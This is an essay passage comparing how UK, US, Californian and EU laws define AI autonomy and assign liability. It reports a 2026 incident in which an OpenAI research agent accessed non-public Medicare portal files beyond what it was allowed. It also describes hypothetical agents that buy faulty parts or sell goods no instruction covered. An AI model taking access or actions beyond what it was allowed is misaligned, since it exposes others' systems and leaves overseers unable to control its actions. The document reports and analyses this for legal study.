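The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a narrower definition. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car at level 2 of the SAE scale doesn't meet this definition, because its driver has to watch the road.

This definition covers most of what Castelfranchi thought a claim about autonomy should specify. The vehicle is autonomous from a driver or monitor, with respect to its own motion, in particular places and circumstances. The same car could meet the definition on a motorway but not in a city center. A passenger can still choose the destination, because "control" in the Act means only control of the vehicle's motion.

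The Act lets a minister authorize a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Each authorized vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to meet these requirements. The entity must be of good repute and financially sound. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorization without the entity's agreement.

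The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Suppose she is on a motorway with the self-driving feature switched on.

1. If the car speeds, she commits no offense. She is protected from liability for the way the car is driven, but this doesn't cover her own condition, so she still has to be sober.
2. The car meets conditions it can't handle and asks her to take over within a set time. Until that time is up, it must go on driving safely, and she keeps her protection.
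3. When the time is up, she loses this protection, whether or not she has taken control.
4. If she hasn't responded, the car must still deal with the situation safely. If it breaches that requirement, she isn't liable for an offense that results.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also doesn't protect her if she leaves the car badly parked, doesn't pay a toll, or tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorized to. To claim the protection, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time.

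The Act is consistent with Matthias's view that a person who gives up control of a machine is less responsible for it, but it uses authorization to avoid the responsibility gap he predicted. The company doesn't become guilty of speeding in the driver's place, but it has a duty to keep the car safe, and regulators can act against it if it fails. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In June 2026, the official text still marked the authorization scheme as not in force.

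### A weapon that selects its targets

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A ship's gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles is therefore autonomous even if a sailor is watching it, ready to switch it off. Under the UK Act, a car that someone is watching in this way does not count as traveling autonomously.

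The two definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The UK Act sets out when a driver may stop paying attention, so its definition depends on whether anyone is watching. The directive identifies weapons that need special scrutiny, and a weapon that picks its own targets may need it even with a supervisor, who might have only seconds to notice a mistake.

The directive's definition doesn't require learning or unpredictability. The ship's gun could meet it while following rules as fixed as version A's, such as firing at anything that approaches above a certain speed. The weapon also doesn't have to choose its own goal to "select" targets, because the navy has already decided that incoming missiles should be destroyed. In Castelfranchi's terms, it needs at most executive autonomy.

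The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them, though the directive exempts certain supervised weapons that defend ships and bases. People who authorize, direct or operate any of these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

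A commander therefore can't avoid these duties by saying that the weapon chose the target. But the directive is department policy and gives victims no right to compensation. It also doesn't determine who is to blame if everyone took appropriate care and the weapon still attacked people who were surrendering. Sparrow's argument about responsibility gaps starts from this case.

### Rules that make autonomy no excuse

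Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI in nearly the same words as the EU does, as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so it covers much more than systems with motives of their own.

AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people. Suppose that the customer injured by the collapsing rack sues the workshop's owner for negligence in California. AB 316 stops the owner from defending herself by saying that version C chose the weak bolts on its own. But she can argue that no careful owner would have foreseen that C would learn to buy from firms that fake their test certificates, which is the kind of point Matthias's argument rests on. The customer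 could therefore still lose because nobody was negligent.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In the EU, the customer's simplest claim would be against the workshop as the rack's manufacturer, and it wouldn't matter whether the owner, a clerk or C chose the bolts.

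A claim against C's developer would depend on whether C itself was defective. Under the directive, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to one recital, a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the resulting harm. This is nearly the opposite of what Matthias concluded about the elevators, because designing a machine that can behave unexpectedly is now a reason for liability.

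Manufacturers can still normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within their control. If C's developer never changed it after selling it, he might say that C was safe until it learned to prefer cheap bolts. The customer could answer that C was defective from the start because it could learn this. The recital supports her, though courts haven't yet had to apply it. The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that member states can restrict.

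Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, which covers injury and damage to private property or data. The workshop couldn't use it to recover lost business if C ordered the wrong bolts. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on negligence claims involving AI, so those claims still depend on national law.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company reported it to Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, through an email address for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had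 found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

On 6 October in Sydney, a parliamentary committee on AI asked OpenAI to explain breaches of Australian government websites. The company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon began by apologising and described the breaches as accidental. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the delay occurred because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

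Kwon was also asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff, and called this "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and would notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident.

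The agent was autonomous in that it chose its own means without a person directing each step. Its goal came from people, much like version B's, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had motives of its own. Its autonomy helps explain what happened in June, but not why OpenAI took four weeks to notify anyone after documenting the incident. Much of Kwon's apology concerned that delay.

Whether anyone committed a crime is unsettled. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but cites no official finding. It reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether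 OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Unauthorized computer access offenses usually require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. That is hard to show if an agent gained access while nobody at the company knew what it was doing.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One suggests a possible "failure to prevent" offense, which a company would commit if it developed a model that did harm and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Like the drunk driver, the company would be answerable for the risk it took, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the model had intentions or that anyone at the company wanted the result. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded".

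Much of this is still only a plan. Albanese said that companies would have to report misaligned behavior and cyber incidents, but the recommendation was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that for now they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. It hasn't published the review's full report, so outsiders can't tell what the review concluded about OpenAI's responsibility.

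### Does any of these laws require an agent to have its own goals?

None of these texts makes autonomy depend on where an agent's goals came from.

| Text | Can a system count if a person is watching it? | Must it learn in use? | Must it form its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Not if the person is ready to step in | No | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No | No |
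| California's AB 316 | Yes | No | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, because it covers all products | No | No |

If a legislature instead adopted Luck and d'Inverno's definition, a system would count as autonomous only if it generated goals from its own motivations. The self-driving car and the ship's gun would no longer count, because people set their goals. A law on autonomous agents would also not cover the Medicare incident, even though the agent was dangerous because it was free to choose its means.

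Courts would also have trouble applying the definition. Two expert witnesses could look at the same code for version D and disagree about whether thrift was a motivation or a goal, and Luck and d'Inverno admit that both could be right. By contrast, video or a data log can show whether anyone was watching the road, and a weapon's design documents can show whether it needs an operator to pick each target.

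The definition would also give developers an incentive to design or describe their systems differently. If the law held developers less liable for agents with their own goals, a developer could reduce his liability by adding a few drives to version B, even though this would make the program harder to control. If the law were stricter with such agents, he could describe D's drives as instructions from its owner.

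A legislature might still have good reason to treat D more strictly than B. When D sells surplus bolts for use in a crane, it does something that no instruction covers, and a regulator's approval for buying bolts would not cover the sale. The law could require the developer to say which goals the program might form and to block any that nobody has assessed. It could add these requirements for programs like D without changing the definition that also covers B and C.
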